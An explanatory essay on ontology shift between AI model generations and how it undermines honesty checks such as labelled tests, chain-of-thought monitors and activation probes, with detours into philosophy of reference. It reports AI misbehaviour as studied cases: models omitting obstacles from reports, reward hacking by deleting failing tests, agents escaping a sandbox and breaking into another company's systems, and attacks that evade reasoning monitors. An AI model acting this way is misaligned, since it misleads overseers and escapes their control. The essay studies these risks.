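# Ontology shift between AI model generations and the meaning of honest reports

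## Honesty checks and what changes when a model is replaced

Ontology shift occurs when a new AI model represents the world with different concepts from the model it replaces. It matters for AI safety because people check a model's honesty by asking questions in their own concepts, and a newer model can answer those questions correctly without sharing the concepts. Suppose a company uses an AI model to monitor its computer systems, and the security staff ask it every morning, "Does anyone outside the company have access to the customer database?" The model works with accounts and permissions. It finds no outside account with permission to open the database, so it answers "No". The staff check and confirm that the answer is right.

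A year later the company installs a newer model, which does not represent access separately. Instead, it estimates how much of the database each person or program it represents could recover by any route. The two models' classifications agree in ordinary cases, because an account holder can recover everything and a stranger almost nothing, so the newer model passes the tests that the older one passed. Then an outside firm's software, which has no account, sends thousands of harmless-looking questions to the company's customer-service chatbot and pieces together most of the records from the replies. When the staff ask their morning question, the newer model answers "No". This might mean that no outsider holds an account, or the model might only have learned that people write "No" beside cases with a clean list of accounts, and the staff cannot tell which from the answer. The right answer isn't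 obvious either, because nobody who framed the question had such a case in mind.

A *model* here is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that are set by training. Its *activations* are the values its simulated neurons take when it processes an input. A *representation* is the pattern of activations by which the model encodes an input or a concept. A *concept* is a distinction that a person or model draws between states of the world, such as between having access and not having it. An *ontology* is the whole set of concepts and variables that a person or model uses to represent the world. The older model is the *predecessor* and its replacement is the *successor*. The *overseer* is the person or model that checks a model's reports.

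A model is honest when its statements match its beliefs, and truthful when they match the facts. A model that reports a false belief can therefore be honest without being truthful, and a deceptive model can make a true statement by accident. "Belief" here means what the model internally represents as true, and implies nothing about consciousness.

### Three kinds of honesty check

The simplest honesty check compares a model's answers with labels that the overseers already trust. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an example from OpenAI's system card for its GPT-6.2 models, the safety document published with them. The two new models performed much like their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, but they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Evaluators can score such a test only if they know what the obstacles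 were. The comparison measures truthfulness, and it bears on honesty only where the overseers have reason to think the model knew the answer. It also assumes that the evaluators and the model count the same things as obstacles, and that agreement on labelled cases carries over to unlabelled ones. In the database example, the overseers had no labels for the cases where the two ontologies differed.

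A second check is to read the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. In Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, another model read the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3-mini to look for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a training objective. This could work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and even GPT-4o, a weaker model than o3-mini, was an effective monitor. That result offers some hope that an older model can oversee a newer one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, recommends more work on the method but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour.

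An overseer that relies on a model's written reasoning assumes that the model writes down the steps its answer depends on, and that it means the same things by its words as the overseer does. The second assumption looks safe for reward hacking in code, because any overseer that knows what a test is can understand a plan to delete a failing test so that the rest will pass.

The remaining check uses a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy version with three neurons. A researcher has the model process many texts about cats and averages the activations, which gives [0.8, 0, 0.35], a direction in three-dimensional space. A simple probe can then score any new input by how far its activations lie along that direction, which it calculates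 by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. An input that produces exactly the cat pattern scores 0.8² + 0.35², or about 0.76. An honesty probe works in much the same way, except that the researcher contrasts honest answers with dishonest ones.

A successor might encode cats just as clearly but with the roles of its first two neurons swapped, as [0, 0.8, 0.35]. The old probe would give that pattern a score of 0.35², about 0.12, and miss the cat. The old probe therefore works only if the successor has the concept and encodes it in the same place. Researchers can fit a new probe to the successor, but they normally need labelled examples, and the labels again use the old concepts. Even within one model, a human word can match a pattern of activations only loosely. Astral Codex Ten describes how a pattern that researchers had taken to mean "God" might respond to any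 vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all.

Developers combine these checks. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the system OpenAI was using in October 2026. Probes scan activations first, reviewer models then examine reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI replayed the record of a July incident in which its agents had escaped a sandbox (a sealed test environment) and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. Replaying a known case is an easier test than a fresh one. The event is also one that everybody would describe the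 same way, because the old concepts still fit a program leaving its sandbox.

### How developers make a successor

How much of the older ontology survives should depend on how the developer makes the new model. Pretraining from scratch preserves the least. The developer starts with random parameters and trains the network to predict enormous amounts of text. Nothing in that process matches the new network's neurons to the predecessor's, and the two networks may not even have the same number of them. Anything the models share comes from learning from similar text about the same world. The design can change too. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before they produce each token (roughly, each word) of written reasoning. More of the work can then happen in activations, where the overseer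 doesn't see it.

Fine-tuning adjusts the predecessor's own parameters on further examples. The successor starts with all of its predecessor's representations, and a short round of training is unlikely to rearrange them. Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher", so the change can look just as small from outside. But if the student starts from different parameters, the training determines its answers without determining how it computes them. Distillation could therefore produce the database case almost by design, and comparing answers is the check least likely to detect it.

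Reinforcement learning usually rewards only outcomes, such as a program that runs correctly. It normally starts from an already trained model, so it also inherits representations. But if a distinction that no human text draws helps the model get results, long enough training can strengthen it, and nothing in the reward preserves the older concepts.

This ordering is based more on how the methods work than on measurement. The closest evidence concerns *controllability*, the degree to which a model can shape its written reasoning when instructed to, for instance by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". OpenAI studied it in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026). The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced controllability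 by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase it. The effect may depend on the kind of reinforcement learning. How well a model can control its written reasoning is also a separate question from whether it retains its predecessor's representations.

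### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Models now do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of September 2026, set out a way to track that share, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the first figures. Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), "leads" is AL4, meaning the model can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, "collaborates", or higher, and none was at AL5.

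These are Anthropic's figures about itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* points out that humans remain involved, that Anthropic does not claim Claude can build its successor alone, and that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Outside checks are hard to obtain. The evaluation organisation METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The policy centre CSET had already complained in *When AI Builds AI* that knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The exact 26% figure therefore deserves some caution, but the rise is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, in the passages that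 Mowshowitz quotes, also classes that model as the company's first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Anthropic's disclosure also shows that software did nearly all the overseeing of its AI agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. When the overseer is itself a model, it judges with the concepts of its own generation.

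Meanwhile, the check on models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is becoming somewhat less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls it the company's primary bet for testing whether alignment training has worked. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the idea as rewarding the outcome of a model's reasoning while leaving the reasoning itself unsupervised, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Yet Pachocki writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" and gives three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the boundary around the unsupervised part. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining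 makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

Six months earlier, OpenAI had presented the models' poor control over their reasoning as reassuring. But the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, which draws on the system card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that monitoring the model's reasoning works substantially less well than it did for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some successful simulated attacks in OpenAI's tests contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. In its November study, OpenAI expects the trend to continue as models grow more intelligent, although it calls its two measures, controllability and skill without written reasoning, imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's trials, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

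Pachocki's reasons for the decline in monitoring concern whether the relevant reasoning is written down, and in a form the model has not manipulated. He does not name ontology shift as a cause. He says smarter models work on "higher-level concepts", but he gives this as a reason why the values they learned in training may fail to carry over to new situations. Ontology shift would remain even if all the relevant reasoning were written down unmanipulated, because a complete and candid chain of thought can still use an old word for a new distinction. The two problems compound each other. As written reasoning becomes less dependable, overseers must rely more on one-word answers and probe scores, which give a model no room to spell out a distinction that its overseer lacks, as written reasoning does.

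Pachocki thinks the difficulties may be surmountable, and newer evidence supports this view. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For reasoning C and output Y, it equals H(Y) − H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y before reading C minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The training improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had been trained to fool a monitor. This result is promising for legibility but is weaker evidence of shared meaning, because mutual information stays the same if every word is replaced by another according to a fixed code. If "access" had come to mean "recoverable by any route"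 without anyone noticing, the reasoning could predict the model's output perfectly and still mislead the security staff.

The staff need a *translation*, a map from the state of the successor's ontology to the values of the concepts in their own. Does such a map exist, so that the successor's estimates of who could recover what still determine who has access? If it exists, can anyone find it, given that a wrong map may agree with the right one on every case the overseers can label? Where no map gives an answer, as perhaps with the outside firm and the chatbot, how should an honest model respond to a question that allows only "Yes" or "No"?

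## How the concepts of two models can differ

Whether a translation exists depends on how the two models divide up the possible states of the world. Two states belong to the same *cell* if a model represents them identically. Every possible state belongs to exactly one cell. A single yes-or-no concept makes two cells, one for the states it applies to and one for the rest. A whole ontology combines many concepts and usually has far more cells.

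In a simple example, a camera that watches a vault has eight possible states, all equally likely. The predecessor's concept "tampered" covers states 1 to 4. Of two possible successors, the *cause model* sorts the states by what went wrong, and the *function model* sorts them by whether the camera still delivers a live view.

| State | Condition of the camera | Old concept | Cause model | Function model |
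|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An intruder plays a recording in place of the live feed | Tampered | Faked picture | Running, no live view |
| 2 | An intruder has taped a photograph over the lens | Tampered | Faked picture | Running, no live view |
| 3 | An intruder has painted over the lens | Tampered | Deliberate damage | Running, no live view |
| 4 | An intruder has cut the power | Tampered | Deliberate damage | Not running |
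| 5 | A storm has cut the power | Not tampered | Accident | Not running |
| 6 | A spider's web covers part of the lens | Not tampered | Accident | Running, live view |
| 7 | The camera works normally, by day | Not tampered | No fault | Running, live view |
| 8 | The camera works normally, by night | Not tampered | No fault | Running, live view |

The cause model splits "tampered" into faked pictures and deliberate damage. It no longer has the single concept, but anyone can rebuild it by joining two cells. Merging can do more harm, because a successor that represented only the camera's position would put all eight states in one cell, from which nobody could rebuild "tampered". The function model's "not running" cell cuts across the old boundary because it combines power cuts caused by an intruder with those caused by a storm.

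A successor may also draw a distinction that nobody had drawn before. The eight states are the finest descriptions the overseers have, so a new distinction makes the list of states longer. Suppose a certain flicker of light can freeze the camera's picture, and only the successor represents this. This usually causes no problem, because a camera that the flicker could freeze but hasn't is still "not tampered". But if a neighbour knowingly puts up a sign with this flicker, the old concept may not determine whether the neighbour has tampered with the camera.

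### Measuring what a translation loses

*Translation loss* is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about an old concept once the new model's state is known. In the example, the new model's state is the cell in which it places the camera. Information theorists call this quantity conditional entropy:

H(old | new) = −Σₙ P(n) Σₒ P(o|n) log₂ P(o|n)

Here n runs over the new cells and o over the old answers, "tampered" and "not tampered". P(n) is the chance that the camera is in cell n, and P(o|n) is the chance of old answer o within that cell. A cell contributes nothing if all its states share one old answer, and one bit times its probability if it divides evenly between the two.

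Every cell of the cause model lies wholly on one side of the old boundary, so its loss is zero. In the function model, only the "not running" cell crosses that boundary. It has a probability of 2/8 and is split evenly between intruder and storm, so the loss is ¼ × 1 = 0.25 bits. The function model's three cells carry about 1.56 bits of information about the camera, compared with 1 bit for the old yes-or-no concept, but they don't fully determine the answer to the old question.

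The loss of 0.25 bits is an average, with a full bit lost in a quarter of the cases and nothing lost in the others. If power cuts happened only once in a thousand cases, and intruders and storms still caused them equally often, the average loss would fall to 0.001 bits. A test on ordinary cases would barely detect it, but the answer during a power cut would still be no better than chance, so an intruder who knew this would have a reason to cut the power.

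High accuracy can also hide a change of meaning. A successor might keep the word "tampered" but apply it to any camera without a live view, which covers states 1 to 5. It would answer correctly in seven states out of eight, and the function model does equally well on average if it guesses during power cuts. But if the new "tampered" and "not tampered" are the successor's only cells, its loss is 0.45 bits, because there is now a one-in-five chance of a storm whenever it reports "tampered". The function model's uncertainty is confined to one cell, which the overseers could learn to distrust. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) judge that a model keeping its old variables but changing their meaning is just as bad as one throwing them away, and worse if nobody notices.

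Translation loss also depends on direction. A successor that distinguishes all eight states can answer every question about "tampered", so the loss from new to old is zero. In the other direction, the answer "tampered" leaves four equally likely states, so log₂ 4 = 2 bits are missing. An honesty check in the old terms needs only the map from new to old. But because of the missing bits, overseers cannot work out a successor's ontology from its answers. For example, the cause model and a model with all eight states can both answer "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" correctly every time, so overseers could not distinguish the two however many such questions they asked.

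### Maps that exist but are hard to find

Zero loss means that the new state determines the old answer, but people may still be unable to work out what that answer is. For the cause model, four labelled examples, one from each cell, are enough to complete the map from new states to old answers. A successor with thirty independent yes-or-no variables has more than a billion cells. Unless a simple rule connects the cells, labelled examples from a few thousand of them don't determine the answers for the rest.

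Some translations follow a simple rule. In one of ARC's examples, an AI represents what is at every point in space, while people think of a diamond as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". A program translates by finding the points where the diamond is and looking up which human category they fall under.

For a harder case, Christiano and colleagues use the Game of Life, a simulated grid of squares that are either alive or dead. At each step, a fixed rule updates every square based on its current state and its number of live neighbours. The AI represents each square. The humans see only the number of live squares in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. The humans' objects can be translated exactly into the AI's terms, because each object corresponds to a precise pattern of squares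 that the AI can look for.

The translation has to spell out the whole pattern, so its length grows in proportion to the number of squares in the object. The rules humans use to predict an object's behaviour grow more slowly. For large enough objects, a description of how humans reason could be shorter than a description of the correct translation, which matters if training favours simple solutions.

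If the successor has lost the information, no amount of labelling or computation will recover the answer from its state, so the overseers need another source, such as an extra sensor, or a successor that keeps the distinction. If the map exists but is complex, a better search might find it. The overseers can't tell which case they are in from a wrong answer during a power cut, because it looks the same in both.

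ARC's report gives an intuitive reason to expect a map between two models' concepts. If both models predict the world well, each must correspond to reality somehow, so a translator could go from the new model to reality and from there to the old one. Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot make this argument precise, or even explain why such maps should exist in general.

### De Blanc's ontological crises

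The earliest written account that Christiano and colleagues know of is Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which is about goals. It considers an agent with a *utility function*, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. The designers define this function over the states of an ontology they understand. If the agent then adopts a better ontology, the function may no longer apply to anything in it, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that learned classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum ontology, and the agent's new model may not contain them at all.

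De Blanc rejects defining the goal over sensor readings, although this could avoid the crisis because the possible readings stay the same when the ontology changes. Designers care about the world outside the agent, and any signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

"Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems", by Peter de Blanc, describes a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. Each model has finitely many hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. De Blanc builds a map, φ, that gives a probability distribution over old states for each new state. The utility of the new state is the average utility under that distribution. He wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and to come close to a one-to-one match when they are nearly alike.

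De Blanc also needs a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. With both maps, the agent can use the old model to predict an action's result. It translates its new state into the old ontology, applies the old model's prediction and translates the result back. If T₀ and T₁ are tables of what an action does in the old and new models, good maps make φ⁻¹T₀φ close to T₁ and φT₁φ⁻¹ close to T₀. The two models must also predict similar sensor readings after translation. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes from one distribution with a code designed for another. A computer then adjusts the maps to make the sum of these divergences as small as it can.

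He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the ends and the squares next to them with their old counterparts. It assigned the new middle square to the two old inner squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. Only the square at the right-hand end had any utility, as most people would expect.

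If the five squares are equally likely, φ leaves about 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the agent's old position, all of it from the middle square, and none about whether the agent has reached its goal. A change of ontology can therefore leave one old question fully answerable and another only partly answerable. De Blanc notes that translating to the other ontology and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of the old inner squares, which return to themselves about 85% of the time, but the new middle square does so only 28% of the time because the old ontology has no matching square.

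De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ontologies. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter thought the philosophical problems were so hard that looking for specific algorithms was at least highly premature. Another asked why de Blanc chose Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can change when the two distributions are swapped. This asymmetry seems a minor problem, since de Blanc fixes the order by treating each model's own predictions as the true distribution.

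Christiano and colleagues raise an objection that matters more for honesty. Suppose the old model predicts that a diamond on a pedestal will stay there and appear on camera. In the new ontology, the agent represents that an intruder has stolen the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens. The screen still shows a diamond, just as the old model predicts for a real one, so De Blanc's criterion is best satisfied when φ maps the photograph to the real diamond. The correct translation would be a state in which the diamond only appears to be there on camera. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that De Blanc never claimed his method would work in the worst case, but an honesty check has to catch cases like this one.

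Much of De Blanc's approach to goals also works for reports. A yes-or-no question assigns an answer to each old state, just as a utility function assigns a number, so φ can turn the successor's state into an answer. If someone asks the agent in the middle square of the corridor, "Are you on the second square from the left?", meaning one of the old four, it reports a probability of 50%. The agent might know its position exactly and be unsure only which old square that position counts as, but a listener would conclude that it was unsure where it was. An agent choosing where to stand can use the average whatever the source of the doubt, but a person who relies on the report needs to know the source. De Blanc's agent also has both ontologies written out as tables, which nobody has for two large neural networks.

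### Which mismatches to expect

ARC's report describes three kinds of mismatch. The most familiar is a change in basic physics, a very large-scale form of splitting in which people think in terms of solid objects and fluids but the AI represents only atoms. Christiano and colleagues consider this picture useful but not very likely. They also expect it to be one of the easier cases, because people could understand how atoms make up objects and fluids.

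An AI might instead use higher-level abstractions than people do. It could make long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without representing what any individual believes or wants. According to the report, someone could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals. But many combinations of individual beliefs could fit the same social trend, so unless the model keeps the details elsewhere, a translation might give only probabilities, which could be of little use for answering a question about one particular person.

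The authors worry most about "messy" mismatches, which cannot be cleanly described as higher or lower levels and which people might not recognise as abstractions at all. They suggest, for example, that a model's rules of thumb about how to think could be mixed with its beliefs about the world, or that it could reason directly from a mass of correlations with no hierarchy. Their main evidence is the language models of 2021, which contained some structures that researchers could recognise and many that they could not. Some of that computation may have no short explanation, and models may become harder to understand as they surpass human abilities. It would then be increasingly unclear whether a model's words expressed its own beliefs or only predicted what a person would say.

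This argument rests on how little researchers understood, and Christiano and colleagues also call more optimistic accounts plausible. Still, their ranking of the dangers makes sense. Atoms follow the same laws everywhere, so a translation rule that people work out in familiar cases has a good chance of holding in strange ones. With a messy ontology, the overseers could have the right translation for every case they had checked and still have little idea what the next answer meant, even if the successor's state determined the answer to every old question and translation lost nothing.

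## Whether a statement in outdated terms can still be true

The idea of translation loss assumes that the old question has an answer, but it may not have one, as when the neighbour put up the flickering sign near the vault camera. Philosophers and historians of science have long studied the same difficulty in theories that scientists later abandoned. Isaac Newton wrote about "mass", and the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley wrote about "dephlogisticated air". No current theory contains either concept quite as its author understood it, yet much of what the two men wrote still seems true.

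When a Newtonian physicist says "The Earth has more mass than the Moon," it is hard to believe that the statement isn't true. But it wouldn't be true if a scientific term referred only to whatever fits its theory's description. Newton's theory describes mass as staying the same at every speed and as giving a body's momentum when multiplied by its velocity. On the usual modern understanding of velocity, no single quantity does both, so "mass" would refer to nothing.

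The *causal theory of reference* avoids this result. On this theory, someone names a sample, later speakers pick up the name from earlier ones, and the name refers to whatever kind of thing the sample belonged to, no matter how wrong everyone's beliefs about it are. *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference* (Kuukkanen, 2010) notes that philosophers often take this theory to solve the problems that changes of meaning raise. It works well for gold. People in antiquity knew nothing of atomic numbers, but apart from some impure samples, they applied their word for gold to the substance with atomic number 79.

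The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, accepts most of this for gold but rejects it for water. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had claimed that "water" referred to H₂O in 1750 just as it did in 1950. But chemists in 1750 treated solids, liquids and gases as different chemical kinds, and being liquid was essential to water. H₂O includes ice and steam, so "Steam is water" changes from false to true if "water" has always meant H₂O. A defender of Putnam can say that the old word meant *liquid* H₂O. Picking out water then takes two properties, where one was enough for gold, and Kuhn asks why it should not take three or four. A bucketful from a well is a sample of H₂O, of liquid and of liquid H₂O, so naming it does not settle which of these kinds the name refers to.

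### Newton's "mass" and partial reference

Two modern quantities each play part of the role that "mass" played in Newtonian physics. A body's *rest mass* is the same at any speed. Its *relativistic mass* is its total energy divided by c², where c is the speed of light. This equals the rest mass times 1/√(1 − v²/c²), so it grows with the body's speed v. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) argues that no fact about Newtonian usage determines which of the two the word stood for. In the terms of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, "mass" *partially refers* to both.

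Field's rule for truth follows from this. A sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise indeterminate.

A body moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass 1/√(1 − 0.36) = 1.25 times its rest mass. In units of rest mass times the speed of light, its momentum is 0.75. In the same units, "mass times velocity" is 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75 if "mass" means relativistic mass, but only 0.6 if it means rest mass.

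| Sentence about the body | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Verdict on Field's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Its momentum is its mass times its velocity | False | True | Indeterminate |
| (B) Its mass is the same as when it was at rest | True | False | Indeterminate |
| A and B are both true | False | False | False |
| At least one of A and B is true | True | True | True |
| It has more mass than either of its halves | True | True | True |

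A and B are each indeterminate, but their conjunction is false because no single reading makes both true. Conjoining A with itself, however, gives a sentence that is still only indeterminate. The status of a compound sentence therefore does not follow from the status of its parts. Someone who checked a Newtonian's statements one at a time would mark A and B "indeterminate" and miss that their conjunction is false.

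"Indeterminate" here means that there is no fact about what a term stood for, rather than a fact we don't know. In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field imagines a foreign community with its own names for the two square roots of −1, which English-speaking mathematicians call i and −i. The two roots are symmetrical, so nothing in the foreigners' mathematics could favour one way of matching the names over the other. Field concludes that there is no hidden fact about which translation is correct. Similarly, a complete record of everything Newton wrote and thought might not settle what "mass" stood for, because he had no reason to distinguish the two quantities.

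The difference is also tiny at ordinary speeds. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the two masses differ by about three and a half parts in ten trillion. Newtonians could use A and B together for two centuries without problems, and nobody could have worked out from their measurements which mass they meant.

Many physicists would say that Newton's word "mass" simply meant rest mass. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, holds that modern relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian one, which does not vary with velocity. If that also settles what Newton's word referred to, B is true and A is false. The physicist Matt Strassler adds a reason to distrust relativistic mass. Although it preserves Newton's formula for momentum, it does not in general preserve the law that force equals mass times acceleration. For a force along the direction of motion at 0.6 of the speed of light, the law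 holds only if the mass is 1.25³, or about 1.95, times the rest mass, which is neither of Field's candidates. But these arguments are about which concept physicists should use now, and they count against Field only if Newton's word already expressed the better concept.

A more serious difficulty for Field is that "mass" may not be the only word with two readings. According to Kuhn, the most significant change from Newton to Einstein was in the vocabulary for space and time. Newton assumed a single time for everybody, so his "velocity" could mean distance divided by the time on the laboratory's clocks or by the time on a clock that travels with the body. The travelling clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25, which makes the second velocity 0.75 of the speed of light. Rest mass times that velocity gives 0.75, the right momentum. On this pair of readings A and B are both true, so their conjunction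 becomes indeterminate instead of false. Field's rule is exact once somebody lists the readings, but its verdicts depend on that list being right.

### "Dephlogisticated air" and the occasion of use

On Field's account, "mass" has the same pair of referents every time a Newtonian uses it. Philip Kitcher's *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978) allows a term's reference to vary from one use to the next. His main example comes from the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the air. When Priestley produced a gas in which a candle burned with unusual vigour, he took it to be ordinary air without its phlogiston, which could therefore absorb more phlogiston than usual. He called it "dephlogisticated air". The gas was oxygen, and phlogiston does not exist.

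On Kitcher's account, what "dephlogisticated air" refers to in a given use depends on the event that gave rise to that use. Suppose Priestley reports that dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning longer than ordinary air does. The remark arises from his encounters with oxygen, so the term refers to oxygen and the remark is true. Suppose he later explains that dephlogisticated air is what remains when phlogiston leaves the air. In this use, the theory's description fixes the reference, and the term refers to nothing because nothing fits the description. The second remark is therefore not true, though whether it is false or has no truth value depends on how one treats empty terms.

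Kitcher calls the set of events that can fix a term's reference in this way its *reference potential*. A term's reference potential can be mixed without anyone noticing, as long as the community believes all the events pick out the same thing. In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) makes reference potential part of a general account of conceptual change.

This explains how Priestley could discover so much about oxygen in the vocabulary of a false theory. It also makes his arguments unreliable. He might reason that the jar contains dephlogisticated air, that dephlogisticated air has lost its phlogiston, and that the jar's contents have therefore lost their phlogiston. The first premise is true when "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen, but the second relies on the description built into the term. The argument looks valid, but the term's reference changes between the premises, and Priestley could not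 have detected the change himself.

Kitcher explains reference by combining causes and descriptions. Cummiskey (2010), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only such a hybrid can explain why theoretical terms sometimes fail to refer. A purely causal theory could assign a referent even to "phlogiston", since something caused every flame that a phlogiston theorist saw, while a purely descriptive theory makes reference fail too easily. Ladyman (2011), in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism*, argues that phlogiston theory got part of the world's causal structure right and that some of its central terms can count as referring, though he doubts that reference is the main issue for scientific realism.

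Stephen Stich criticises philosophers, Kitcher among them, who adopt a theory of reference and then draw conclusions from it about what exists. He contends that they leave a crucial step undefended. The objection has some force here, because someone who preferred a purely descriptive theory would say that Priestley's remark about the candle was not true, and Kitcher cannot answer just by saying that his own theory makes it true. His better argument is that his theory explains Priestley's success. Priestley could learn to produce the gas and predict its behaviour because many of his remarks were responses to oxygen.

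### When history settles the meaning

In both accounts so far, the facts that determine a verdict are in place when the speaker speaks. Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) describes a case in which they are not. The people of an isolated island have the word "bird" but have never seen an aeroplane. In one version, they first see an aeroplane in flight. They call it and later aeroplanes birds, and feel that they are using the word as they always have. In the other version, they first come across an aeroplane on the ground, with people inside, and treat it as a kind of house. These islanders later deny that aeroplanes are birds, and they too feel that nothing about the word has changed.

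The islanders used "bird" identically in the two versions until the day of the encounter. An accident of timing, rather than anything in their earlier practice, decided whether "That aeroplane is a bird" was true. Field could describe the earlier word as partially referring both to the animals and to flying things in general. But that would miss how natural the later use feels to the islanders, who would not recognise that they had made a choice.

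Something similar happened in physics, where some textbooks used "mass" for relativistic mass, while the modern usage that Okun defends reserves it for rest mass. If the older usage had lasted, we might now see A as one of Newton's successes and B as an obvious mistake of his.

Kuhn shows that members of a single community can learn the same term in different ways without the difference being apparent. One physics student learns "mass" through Newton's second law, as the ratio of force to acceleration, and then discovers the law of gravity by observation. Another learns it through gravitational attraction and discovers the second law by observation. The two students apply the word to the same things and agree on every law. If astronomers then find that the Moon's orbit does not match the theory, the first student can revise the law of gravity but not the second law, which is part of what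 she means by "mass". The opposite is true for the second student. No test on ordinary cases would have shown this difference. Kuhn admits that real students usually learn by a mixture of routes, which makes the contrast less sharp.

### Sentences that are not candidates for truth

In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) divides the evaluation of a scientific statement into two steps, asking first whether it is a "candidate for true/false" at all and then whether the evidence supports it. The first answer depends on the speaker's *lexicon*, the structured vocabulary that a community uses to sort things into kinds.

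Under what Kuhn calls the *no-overlap principle*, two kinds in a lexicon can share members only if one kind contains the other, as the kind "animal" contains the kind "dog". No dog is also a cat, and a community that found a creature that was both would have to redesign part of its classification.

His astronomical example shows why this blocks translation. For Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, the planets were the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. Copernicus removed the Sun and the Moon and added the Earth. The two kinds share five members and neither contains the other, so a Copernican cannot add Ptolemy's kind to his own lexicon without breaking the principle. Kuhn concludes that nobody can express the content of Copernicus's statement "Planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's classification.

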